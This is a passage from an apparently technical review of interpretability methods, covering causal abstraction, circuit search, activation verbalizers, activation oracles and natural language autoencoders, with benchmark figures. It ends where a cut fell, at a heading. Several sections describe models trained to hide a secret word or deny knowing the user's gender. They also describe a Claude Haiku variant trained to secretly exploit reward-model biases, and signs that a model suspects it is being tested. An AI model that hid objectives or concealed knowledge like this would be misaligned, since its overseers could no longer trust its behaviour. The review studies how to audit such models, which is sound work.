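Their benchmark has 29 grammatical tasks. In one of them, "The author near the senators" should lead to "is", and "The authors near the senators" to "are". Each method chooses a single direction a of length 1, and the swap changes the activation only along it:

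h_new = h_base + (a·h_source − a·h_base)·a

DAS trains the vector *a* directly to make the model predict the source sentence's next word. A linear probe learns to separate the two types of sentence from their activations, and its weights then serve as *a*.

Arora and colleagues measured the effect of a swap by how far it shifts the odds between the two words. Suppose the model gives "is" six times the probability of "are" before the swap, and "are" ten times the probability of "is" afterwards. The effect is log(6 × 10), or about 4.1, and zero would mean no effect. Selectivity adjusts this measure for how well the method does on the arbitrary mapping. These are the averages for some of the Pythia models:

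| Parameters | Effect, DAS | Effect, probe | Selectivity, DAS | Selectivity, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 3.94 | 1.16 | 1.84 | 1.38 |
| 70 million | 7.60 | 2.70 | 2.87 | 2.86 |
| 160 million | 7.93 | 3.13 | 2.93 | 3.27 |
| 1 billion | 10.74 | 3.66 | 3.34 | 4.24 |
| 6.9 billion | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.48 | 3.79 |

DAS had by far the largest effect at every model size, but the probe had higher selectivity from 160 million parameters upwards. This reversal may be partly due to Arora and colleagues reporting the better of two probes for models above 70 million parameters. Even so, DAS loses much of its advantage when the methods are compared on selectivity rather than effect. DAS optimises the same output that the benchmark scores, which also helps it impose rules that the model never learned.

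The maps in this experiment were about as simple as possible, with one direction and no non-linear steps. Restricting the map to linear functions therefore reduces the problem that Sutter and colleagues found but doesn't remove it.

### Linear maps that join unrelated directions

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), the newest work on restricting alignment maps, explains how a linear map can go wrong. It considers the false hypothesis that a language model chooses between "is" and "are" by the subject's gender. A competent English model uses the subject's number, but it may also represent gender, and a map can combine the two.

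Suppose an activation contains two numbers. The first is −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman", and no later layer uses it to choose a verb. The second makes the model predict "are" if it is positive and "is" if it is negative. Both words are singular, so their activations are (−3, −1) and (3, −1). Swapping either number between the two activations leaves the verb unchanged, because the first has no effect on the verb and the second is −1 in both.

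When the swap acts along the diagonal between the two directions, with "man" as the base and "woman" as the source, the formula above raises both numbers by 3, which gives (0, 2). The second number is now positive, so the model predicts "are", which matches the false hypothesis. Exchanging the base and source gives (0, −4), so the model predicts "is". Every swap agrees with the hypothesis, although the model doesn't choose verbs by gender.

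*Parasite Features* calls the result a parasite feature. It proves that a linear map can always create such a feature if one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another steers the output. A similar theorem covers rotations under stricter conditions.

The maps used in the experiments were only slightly more flexible than rotations, adding a linear transformation of two of the rotated coordinates. One such map made gender control the verb in Pythia-1B. Because that hypothesis is implausible, the paper also tested a plausible one about addition. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and a benchmark included the hypothesis that it keeps track of whether to carry a one. If the base is 27 + 64 and the source is 18 + 11, which needs no carry, replacing the base's carry with the source's should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find this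 variable, but the more flexible map found it.

Further tests suggested that this was also a parasite feature. The direction that separated sums with and without a carry was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. Deleting both directions lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random pairs of directions left it at 99.1%. The same kind of map could also use the carry to change answers by amounts other than 10. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, by contrast, the separating and steering directions were aligned.

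This is good evidence that the map had not found the carry the model uses. It isn't conclusive, because models sometimes compensate for deleted parts, as the paper acknowledges. Llama may also represent the carry in a non-linear way that the map missed.

Comparing the trained model with a random one might not reveal this kind of error. A trained model could have clearer directions for both gender and number, so a parasite feature could score much higher on it than on a random network. Testing a deliberately false hypothesis on the same trained model is a better check.

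Makelov and colleagues made a similar criticism of DAS earlier. They showed that a swap can combine a direction that later layers ignore with one that is normally dormant, and called the result an interpretability illusion. According to *Parasite Features*, Wu and colleagues defended DAS by replying that a genuine representation may lie partly along directions that later layers ignore, so using those directions does not make an explanation wrong. That is a fair reply to Makelov and colleagues, but not to the gender example, where the two directions represent unrelated things.

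Wu and colleagues also argued that explanations from DAS remain useful because they let people predict and control what a model does. This is a good defence for someone who only wants control, since the gender swap does change the verb, but it doesn't support the claim that the model itself chooses verbs that way.

Neither paper recommends giving up on causal abstraction. Sutter and colleagues (2025) advise using linear maps when there is reason to expect linear representations, and otherwise balancing a map's accuracy against its complexity. *Parasite Features* encourages researchers to try more flexible maps when simple ones fail, as long as they check whether the resulting pathways are parasitic.

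### Many circuits in one small network

Some researchers start with a circuit rather than an algorithm. They look for a small part of the network that reproduces the behaviour by itself, then interpret its components. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether this leads to a single explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit.

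A search of one network found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each. The opposite approach, which started with two candidate algorithms and tried to match their steps to neurons in the same network, gave 159 different mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), including some for each algorithm.

In another of their networks, one neuron can be read as two different logic gates. They read a neuron as a gate by choosing a cut-off and treating activations above it as true. With a cut-off of −0.003, the neuron was a NAND gate, which is false only when both inputs are true. With a cut-off of 0.321, it was a NOR gate, which is true only when both inputs are false. The neuron's activation evidently falls as more inputs become true, and each gate describes only part of this pattern.

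Not all of the explanations are as different as the totals suggest. In the same network, four formulas for XOR had perfect mappings, including these two:

- not (A and B), and (A or B)
- not ((A and B) or not (A or B))

Both formulas can use the same two neurons, with the meanings of true and false reversed, so they describe almost the same computation. Whether a neuron computes NAND or NOR is a more serious disagreement.

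Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. They could not search the whole network, but this result suggests that the problem is not limited to tiny networks.

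They also found multiple explanations in random networks that happened to compute a logic gate without any training. Unlike the random Pythia models, which could not do the task, these networks do compute the gate, so a circuit found in one might be a correct explanation. But the usual criteria don't show which of the many explanations is correct, and the same is true after training.

Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation has to be unique. Physicists, for instance, use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities but make the same predictions. For researchers who want a unique explanation, Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria than IIA, which only partly implements causal abstraction. The full theory also requires an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. Choosing the smallest circuit is not enough, because size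 did not single out one explanation in their experiments.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned such requirements into statistical tests. They assessed how well a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, how far the behaviour is localised in the circuit, and whether the circuit contains unnecessary parts. They applied the tests to six circuits from earlier research. Circuits built into a model by hand matched the ideal properties, while those discovered in transformers met the criteria to varying degrees.

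The built-in circuits provide a check on the tests, because a test that rejects a circuit known to be there is of little use. A test for unnecessary parts can rule out some of the larger circuits in a collection like the one Méloux and colleagues found. But two different circuits can both be free of unnecessary parts, so passing these tests does not show that a circuit is the only explanation.

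## Descriptions of activations that can be written from the input alone

A verbalizer describes a target model's activations in English, so its output doesn't need a person to interpret it the way a circuit or an alignment map does. But a verbalizer is also a language model, so it can give a good answer about the activations without picking up anything the target has learned. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested two popular methods for this problem.

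### Passing activations to another model

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, copy an activation from the target model into a second run with a different prompt. Suppose a sentence mentions the United States. The researcher runs the target on it and saves the activation at the word "States" in some layer ℓ. The verbalizer, which is usually the same model, then runs on the prompt "The largest city in x". When it reaches a chosen layer m, the saved activation replaces the one at x:

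h_m(x) ← f(h_ℓ("States"))

If the two models are the same, f leaves the activation unchanged. Otherwise f is a learned map between the two models' activations. The verbalizer then continues as normal and writes up to 20 tokens. If they include "New York City", the answer counts as correct.

The saved activation only has to convey "United States", because the verbalizer can supply the name of the city from its own weights. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the computation after the copying can add information. In their tests on the language model GPT-J, a Patchscope named companies' CEOs with 48% accuracy, compared with 5% for a linear probe. A probe can only give answers from its training data, and half of their 12 tasks had fewer than 40 data points, so the verbalizer's own knowledge probably accounted for a large part of the Patchscope's advantage.

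*LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2026) trains the verbalizer instead. In its method, latent interpretation tuning (LIT), the verbalizer starts as a copy of the target. The target gets an instruction such as "Imagine you are a pirate", followed by a question about the colour of the sky. The verbalizer takes as input the target's layer 15 activations and a question such as "How will the assistant speak?", and learns to answer "Like a pirate". The training set had 16,732 examples. LIT can use the activations of a whole text, whereas a Patchscope uses the activation of one token.

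Pan and colleagues noticed that the verbalizer could simply copy the pirate instruction from the activations at the instruction's tokens, so they sometimes supplied only the activations from the question about the sky. This makes copying harder but doesn't rule it out, because attention carries information about the instruction to later tokens.

The same problem affects their comparison with GPT-4. A hidden instruction told the target to imitate a famous person, and the task was to identify that person. LIT beat GPT-4 by 18.7 percentage points on the harder set of people, but GPT-4 received only the conversation, while the target also received the hidden instruction. A true input-only baseline would have included that instruction. Still, LIT can evidently recover information about text that an auditor can't see, which is useful.

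### The same questions without activations

Li and colleagues returned to six fact-extraction tasks that both earlier papers had used, such as naming a country's currency or the constellation of a star. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B, using each model as both target and verbalizer. Their input-only baseline was the same model with the original text, the question and no activations. These are the average accuracies:

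| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

Patchscopes was at a disadvantage because it received a single activation, while the baseline received the whole text. Its scores were also unstable. When Li and colleagues ran the Llama experiment one job at a time instead of in parallel on several GPUs, Patchscopes' average rose from 0.38 to 0.49.

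Ghandeharioun and colleagues kept only facts that GPT-J could state when continuing an ordinary text prompt. This makes sense for testing whether an activation still identifies its subject, since GPT-J couldn't produce a fact it hadn't learned. But a text-only baseline using those prompts would therefore have scored 100%. Pan and colleagues did not report a text-only baseline for these tasks. They compared LIT on Llama 3 with linear probes, using probe scores from the earlier experiments on GPT-J.

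LIT did significantly better than the baseline on two of the Llama tasks, naming athletes' sports (0.84 against 0.76) and their positions (0.66 against 0.59). These tasks contain two-thirds of all the examples, so averaging over examples instead of tasks would put LIT ahead, at about 0.71 to 0.66. This is still weak evidence of privileged information, because LIT learned in training to answer briefly, while the baseline's answers tended to be longer, and answers after the twentieth token didn't count.

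### Recovering the text first

The baseline shows that the text is enough to answer most of these questions, but a verbalizer doesn't receive the text. Li and colleagues therefore tested whether a verbalizer could recover it from the activations. They trained separate models to reconstruct passages from Llama's layer 15 activations, using a collection of 8.8 million passages.

With the activations of every token, the reconstructions were almost exact. They scored 95 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share. With a single activation, the best score was 13. One reconstruction kept the structure of the text but changed the stadium, turning "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" into "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005".

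An ordinary Llama model then answered the questions from the reconstructed text alone.

| Task | LIT | Text from all activations | Patchscopes | Text from one activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Food's country of origin | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
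| Product's company | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Star's constellation | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.05 |

Inversion matched or beat LIT on four tasks and did worse on the two about athletes. With a single activation, it did much worse than Patchscopes on the athlete and constellation tasks.

Part of that gap comes from the scoring. A Patchscope inserts the activation at each of the verbalizer's 32 layers in turn, and counts as correct if any of the 32 outputs contains the right word. When Li and colleagues used only one source layer and one target layer, Patchscopes scored between 0.06 and 0.16, and the inversion results in the table were better on every task except constellations. LIT also stayed ahead of inversion on both athlete tasks, so their claim that inversion always wins under these conditions is not quite right.

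Recovering the text is unsurprising, since even untrained transformers almost never give two texts the same activations. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that this remains true after training and presents an algorithm that recovers the exact text. Successful inversion therefore shows that LIT could get its scores on most of these tasks by recovering the text, but doesn't prove that it does. One newer method, *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), explicitly recovers the text, then has a separate model answer from that text alone.

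### Invented people

A better test needs facts that the target has been trained on but the verbalizer hasn't. Li and colleagues created a dataset called PersonaQA, which describes 72 fictional people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. They made three versions of it and fine-tuned a separate Llama target on each, using 500 biographies and interviews per person. They did not train the verbalizers on any version.

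The target then read only "My name is" followed by the person's name, and the verbalizer had to give the person's attributes. The table shows the accuracy for countries.

| Version | Example | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Mohammad Aziz, from Pakistan, likes cricket | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| Shuffled | Mohammad Aziz, from France, likes skiing | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
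| Fantasy | Gravos Brixuna, from Veloria, likes Zephyrball | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

On the original version, LIT was twice as accurate as the text-only baseline. Without the other two versions, readers could easily have mistaken this gap for evidence of privileged information. A verbalizer that recovers the name "Mohammad Aziz" can guess Pakistan, but shuffling the attributes makes that guess wrong.

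Li and colleagues also compared LIT's answers about the shuffled model with the original countries, and 94% matched. LIT therefore kept giving the country that fitted the name, even though the target had learned a different one.

This is the strongest evidence in the paper that LIT does not report what a target learned in fine-tuning. Li and colleagues attribute the answers to the verbalizer's own knowledge, but the answers could also come partly from the target. The target also started as a Llama model, and fine-tuning on 72 people probably did not erase its association between the name and Pakistan.

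LIT's answers do seem to have depended partly on the target's weights. With the same names and questions, LIT gave the original country for 72% of people when the target had learned those countries, and for 94% when the target had learned others. A faithful explanation would have given the original countries more often when the target had learned them.

Patchscopes seemed to do better on some shuffled attributes, with 0.24 for sports and 0.27 for board games, against 0.03 and 0.00 for the baseline. But the baseline had only one attempt. When Li and colleagues asked Llama each question 32 times without activations, and accepted any correct answer, it scored 0.19 on both. Many attempts can make even very poor guessing look like knowledge. If each independent guess has a 1% chance of being right, the chance that at least one of 32 is right is

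1 − 0.99³² ≈ 0.28

Both methods scored zero on every attribute in the fantasy version. The target had learned many of these facts, and completed sentences about them with 50% to 92% accuracy, depending on the attribute. However, the test is very hard, because the verbalizer would have to spell out "Veloria", a word it had never seen, from activations at a person's name. This failure doesn't show that it would also miss a familiar fact.

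The wording of a question can mislead a verbalizer too. When Li and colleagues gave LIT activations from a text about a New Zealand coin and added to the question that the currency must be the shekel, LIT's answer was the shekel. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) cites a similar finding for Patchscopes, where familiar associations can override the context stored in the activation.

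### When only the verbalizer knows the facts

Li and colleagues then made the fantasy test fairer. They created 200 people, with at most ten possible answers for each attribute. They trained the target on facts about all 200 and the verbalizer on facts about roughly 160, then tested the verbalizer on the other 40. Its training therefore covered words such as "Veloria" but not the facts about the people in the test. They also trained a linear probe on the target's activations for the same 160 people.

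The second experiment kept the verbalizer, which had information about the fantasy world, but used an ordinary Llama without that information as the target. The table compares the two experiments. "Recall" is how often the fine-tuned target correctly completed sentences about the attribute.

| Attribute | Recall | Probe | LIT, target taught | LIT, target not taught | Patchscopes, target taught | Patchscopes, target not taught |
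|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Food | 0.91 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Drink | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Music | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Sport | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Board game | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.50 |

Li and colleagues argue that a faithful verbalizer should score zero when the target model hasn't learned the facts. A verbalizer should indeed indicate when it finds no answer, but one that always answers will sometimes be right by luck. Guessing among ten equally common answers scores 0.10, and it can score higher if there are fewer answers or some are more common. LIT's 0.12 for countries is therefore close to chance.

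LIT scored much higher on food, at 0.45. It probably recovered the person's name from the activations and then recalled the food from its own training. If so, both sources of error affected the result. Part of the score could also come from some foods being more common answers than others, since the probe also did best on food. A baseline that always gives the most common answer would have shown how much.

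The Patchscopes scores are even harder to interpret. If each of the verbalizer's 32 attempts were a random choice among ten answers, at least one would be right about 97% of the time. The real chance level is probably lower, because the outputs won't always be on the list or independent of each other. Nobody has measured it, so a score of 0.50 is not yet evidence that the answer was stored in either model.

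For the 40 new people, the verbalizer had no stored facts to fall back on. Li and colleagues take its improvement from zero as a sign that a verbalizer needs to share the target's knowledge. The verbalizer may instead have needed the vocabulary, and once it had that, could read a little from the activations. LIT averaged 0.24 across the six attributes, about the same as the probe's 0.25. But with only 40 people, a single score of 0.20 is weak evidence, since guesses with a 10% chance of being right would score at least that high about 4% of the time.

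The probe's poor results suggest that some of the failures come from the activations rather than the verbalizer. The target completed 97% of the sentences about sports correctly, but the probe found the right sport for only 25% of people. The target may retrieve a person's sport only when the text asks about it, which would leave little to find at the name. Alternatively, the fact might be there in a form that a linear probe can't read, or 160 people may have been too few to train a probe on activations with 4,096 dimensions. For countries, the target's recall was only 0.20, so no method was likely to read much from its activations.

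Where a model stores a fact can depend on how the model learned it. In *Physics of Language Models* (2023), probes could predict a person's employer from the name only 2% of the time when the model had seen one biography per person, but nearly 100% of the time when it had trained on several biographies with the facts in different orders. PersonaQA's training texts were also varied, which should have helped. But when Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the dataset in *Activation Oracles*, their fine-tuned models answered over 80% of open questions correctly and fell almost to chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts. A verbalizer can't reliably report knowledge that the target model itself uses so inconsistently.

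### Whether verbalizers ignore the activations

When a verbalizer only matches a text-only baseline, the benchmark can't show whether the verbalizer used anything beyond the text. This is a serious fault in the benchmark, but the verbalizer may still have used the activations, and some of Li and colleagues' other results suggest that it did.

For example, they trained Ministral to read Llama's activations. It scored between 0.00 and 0.20 on the six fact-extraction tasks, although it could answer most of the questions from text. LIT scored between 0.41 and 0.84 with Llama as both target and verbalizer. If LIT relied only on the question and its own knowledge, the source of the activations would not matter. It therefore needs activations it can read, at least to identify the subject.

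Patchscopes can also show part of how a model processes a text. Ghandeharioun and colleagues ran the language model Vicuna 13B on "Diana, Princess of Wales" and gave the verbalizer the last word's activation from successive layers. From the first two layers, the verbalizer described a country in the United Kingdom. From layer 5 it described a title given to the wife of the Prince of Wales, and from layer 6 Diana herself. A text-only baseline has no layers to compare, so it couldn't show this progression. The verbalizer supplied the details about Diana, but the layer at which they appeared depended on how much of the name the target model had combined by then.

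In another experiment, Li and colleagues described a person by their shuffled attributes and ended the text with "Their name is". The target had learned the shuffled facts, while the verbalizer had learned the original ones. At the last layers tested, Patchscopes gave part of the correct name 14% of the time, compared with 0% when the target had also learned the original facts. It never gave the full name. Neither the text nor the verbalizer's training linked those attributes to that name, so the information came from the target.

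Li and colleagues point out that the name the verbalizer gave was mostly the target's own next word. Because the two models are closely related, copying a late activation from the target into the same layer of the verbalizer lets the verbalizer output that word. The name is not privileged information, because anyone could get it by letting the target complete the sentence.

The same limitation applies to PersonaQA as a whole. Its targets often output the facts when prompted, so even a perfect score would show only that the information came from the target, not that reading activations was the only way to get it. Finding privileged information requires a target that contains information it doesn't output when questioned.

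Li and colleagues suggest testing on inputs to which the target and the verbalizer would respond differently, and checking whether the target's activations change the verbalizer's answer. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a newer kind of verbalizer gave three different answers for one text after three differently fine-tuned models had processed it. A verbalizer that only recovered the input text from the activations would have given the same answer each time.

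## Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders

Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders (NLAs) are newer kinds of verbalizer than those Li and colleagues tested. Activation oracles answer questions about activations, while NLAs describe an activation without being asked a question. Anthropic already uses NLAs to audit its Claude models before release. Both tools can still recover the input text or rely on their own knowledge, so the useful tests are those where neither approach would produce the right answer.

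### Training an activation oracle

Karvonen and colleagues introduced activation oracles in December 2025. They built on the LatentQA approach with more varied training, using about a million examples of three kinds.

| Training task | What the target reads | What the oracle has to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | A conversation under an instruction, such as to act like a pirate | "What is the assistant's tone?" |
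| Classification | For example, a film review | "Is this sentiment positive?" |
| Context prediction | Ordinary text or a conversation | Up to 20 tokens before or after the activations |

The oracle's prompt contains a question and one placeholder token for each activation. After the oracle's second layer, the method adds the target's activation v to the placeholder's activation h, scaled to the same length:

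h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

A language model given the text could attempt all three tasks without activations, and context prediction directly trains text inversion when the missing tokens come first. Success on these tasks is therefore little evidence that an oracle can report what the target has learned. To test this, Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles only on activations from the original target, then applied them to fine-tuned copies of it.

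### Secrets that the prompt does not contain

In the Taboo test, 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B had each learned to help a user guess a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. The oracle received activations from prompts that didn't contain the word and named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. A second test used models trained to know their user's gender but deny knowing it. In a third, a copy of Llama 3.3 70B followed instructions written in base64, a standard way of encoding text. The oracle scored 59% on this test, compared with 52% for the best earlier method.

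Text inversion can't recover the Taboo word, because the word isn't in the text. But the base64 instruction is in the prompt, and a language model that can decode base64 could read it there, so a good score on that test is weaker evidence about the target model.

Karvonen and colleagues compared the oracles with methods that question the target without using its activations. The best of these methods had the target complete a user message that began with words such as "The secret is". The oracles matched or beat the questioning methods on two of the three tests and did worse on the other. A secret that can be obtained by questioning the target is not privileged information, even if the prompt doesn't contain it.

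The oracles also improved on PersonaQA, the dataset of invented people. With shuffled attributes, accuracy on open-weight models rose from about 5% for an untrained oracle to 14% after full training. It reached 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5, although training made no clear difference there. Many answers applied to only three to five of the 100 people, so always giving the same answer would score around 5%. The higher scores suggest that some of what the targets had learned reached the oracles.

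An oracle usually answers even when it has little evidence. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) reports that an oracle's stated confidence was not a useful indicator of whether its answer was correct on the secret-word task. Agreement between 20 sampled answers was a much better indicator, but it can't reveal every error because a verbalizer may repeat the same wrong answer.

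### A benchmark designed around text inversion

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) describe text inversion as a major obstacle to evaluating oracles. To discourage it in training, they had another language model split a target model's written reasoning into two parts and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but the activations might help to answer it. Training on these questions instead of the older ones about hidden instructions raised the oracle's score on AObench, their new benchmark, from 0.244 to 0.310, where zero is chance. Further changes raised it to 0.435.

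One AObench test keeps the tokens under study fixed and varies the text before them. For example, "it was very cold" might follow a passage about soup or one about Antarctica. If the oracle's answer changes, the oracle must be using more than those four words. It could still be using text inversion, because attention carries information about the earlier passage into the activations. The test can therefore show that the oracle is sensitive to the wider input, but not that it is sensitive to what the target model learned.

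Bauer and colleagues also briefly tried an input-only baseline, a copy of the same model trained on the preceding text instead of the activations. It performed about as well as the oracle, but they were too unsure of the result to treat it as strong evidence. They point out that such a copy could compute the same activations internally. An oracle might still be useful for auditing a different model, even if it added nothing when monitoring the one it was copied from.

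The results of *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, the method that answers only from recovered text, show the advantage of knowing the text more clearly. All three methods were tested on the same questions about passages that Llama 3.1 8B had read. It scored 0.61, an activation oracle scored 0.42, and LatentQA scored 0.48. Part of the lead may come from the scoring, because the same language model judged the answers in training and in the final test. Even so, a method limited to recovered text did best, so these scores mainly measure how much of the input a verbalizer can recover.

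### From an activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained verbalizers without questions. An NLA has two parts. A verbalizer V turns an activation h into a short description z, and a reconstructor R turns the description back into an activation. Training minimises the average of

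‖h − R(z)‖², where z = V(h)

Both parts start as copies of the target, but the reconstructor has only the layers up to the one that h comes from. The reconstructor learns directly from the error. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones with lower error more likely. A penalty for moving too far from its starting version helps keep the descriptions readable.

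The Anthropic team created that starting version by showing Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and asking which features a language model would use to predict the next words. Claude saw only the text. The team then trained the two parts of the NLA on Claude's guesses paired with the target's activations. Explained variance is typically 0.3 to 0.4 after this stage and reached 0.6 to 0.8 after reinforcement learning.

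### Why good reconstruction is not enough

Explained variance is already about half its final value when the verbalizer has only learned to imitate descriptions of the text. An accurate description of the input is apparently enough to reconstruct much of an activation.

In the extreme case, a verbalizer could copy out the input. The reconstructor has the same early layers as the target, so it could process the copied text and produce nearly the same activation. The description would then contain nothing about what the target does with the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that their NLAs can't copy everything, because descriptions have fewer than 500 tokens and the training activations came from longer texts. But they found descriptions that quoted whole sentences from the input.

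Better reconstruction doesn't reliably make descriptions more useful either. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B and tested them throughout training. The descriptions soon got better at revealing when a book was written, or which technique might be behind a maths answer given without working. They later got worse at both while reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details useful for reconstruction may have displaced more informative ones.

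The training reward can also overlook true information. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, show this for activations scaled to length 1. If μ(z) is the average of all activations that could have produced description z, the lowest possible expected error is

2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The average is zero, so the error is 2. A description that correctly rules out north and south leaves east and west, whose average is also zero. The error is still 2, so the verbalizer gets no reward for halving the possibilities.

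### Edited descriptions and hidden objectives

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used edited descriptions to test whether NLAs capture something that affects the target's behaviour. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a first line of verse about someone grabbing a carrot. At the end of the line, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit, the word the model then used as its rhyme. The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, and changed the target's activation by

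α · ‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖, where Δ = R(edited) − R(original)

and α sets the strength. With a strong enough change, "mouse" and "house" replaced "rabbit" as the most common rhymes, although the method worked only about half the time.

The edit might just have made the word "mouse" more likely. In a second experiment, the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. The model usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced more odd answers than adding a random vector did, which is harder to explain as making one word more likely. However, the set-up was fragile, and its behaviour did not seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

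Both experiments show that the reconstructor can turn words into changes that affect the target. They are weaker evidence that the verbalizer read a plan or belief from the activation, because a reader of the verse could also guess "rabbit", and the reconstructor accepts any description. A useful control would edit a description that Claude wrote from the text alone. If that edit changed the rhyme equally well, the result would not depend on the verbalizer.

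The same paper describes an audit of a Claude Haiku 3.5 variant with a hidden objective. Its developers had trained it on invented research about biases in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. They then trained it to secretly exploit many of those biases. An auditing agent with an NLA and chat access to the model could find the cause of its behavior without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help.

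The NLA's training text didn't mention the invented research, but Anthropic had initialised the NLA from the altered Haiku itself, so the verbalizer's weights already contained information about the research, as the paper acknowledges. Running this NLA on activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would show how much its reports depended on the target model. The audit was still a practical success, since the auditors found the secret.

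The researchers also used NLAs to look for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. Making test prompts more realistic tended to reduce these signs, but anyone reading the new prompts might also have found them less like a test. In another experiment, the researchers kept the prompts the same and added a vector associated with being tested to the target's activations. This made the signs more common, and adding the opposite vector made them less common. This is better evidence that NLAs respond to activations, although the text wasn't completely fixed because the target wrote new answers each time.

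### False claims about the text

NLA descriptions often contain false details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked claims about the input and found that general themes were more often correct than names or quotations. For example, an NLA correctly identified a text's subject as Korean historical records but mentioned a chronicle that was not in the text. Claims that appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. Removing true claims harmed reconstruction more on average than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual errors.

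In Anthropic's experiments, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, but Lek and colleagues found that it rose in three open-weight models as reconstruction improved. They also developed Flow-NLA, which rewards a description for helping to recover an activation from noisy versions of it. The reward can therefore reflect information that the average leaves out. The table shows the percentage of claims that the source text contradicted or did not support.

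| Target | Anthropic's released NLA | NLA trained by Lek and colleagues | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6 | 83.7 | 71.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1 | 77.8 | 60.8 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | – | 81.3 | 72.8 |

Despite these errors, a language model given only an NLA's description picked the true continuation of the text from ten options more than 95% of the time. To check that this didn't depend only on the general topic, Lek and colleagues swapped in descriptions of closely related texts with different answers. The right description made the correct answer more likely than the swapped one did, and this advantage grew early in training.

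These measurements compare descriptions with the source text, so they assess accuracy about the input. A correct report of a Taboo word would count as unsupported, because the word isn't in the text. But hidden knowledge can't explain errors such as inventing three names for a musician whose real name was in the source.

Lek and colleagues cite an experiment that shows how much an NLA's starting descriptions matter. Researchers trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B. One started with Claude's normal guesses about what the model was processing, and the other with descriptions Claude had deliberately made false. The target and later training were the same. The normal NLA reached an explained variance of 0.70 and the other reached 0.68, but only 7.6% of the normal NLA's claims were plausible, compared with 0.7% of the other's.

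Two verbalizers can describe the same activations very differently and still allow nearly equal reconstruction. The difference must come from their training, since the target did not change. The false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that word may have carried much of the useful information. When the researchers added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every starting description, reinforcement learning removed it within 100 training steps. A fixed sentence takes up space without distinguishing one activation from another, so training creates pressure to remove it. That pressure is weaker for a false detail that varies with the text and helps the reconstructor.

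### The same text with different weights

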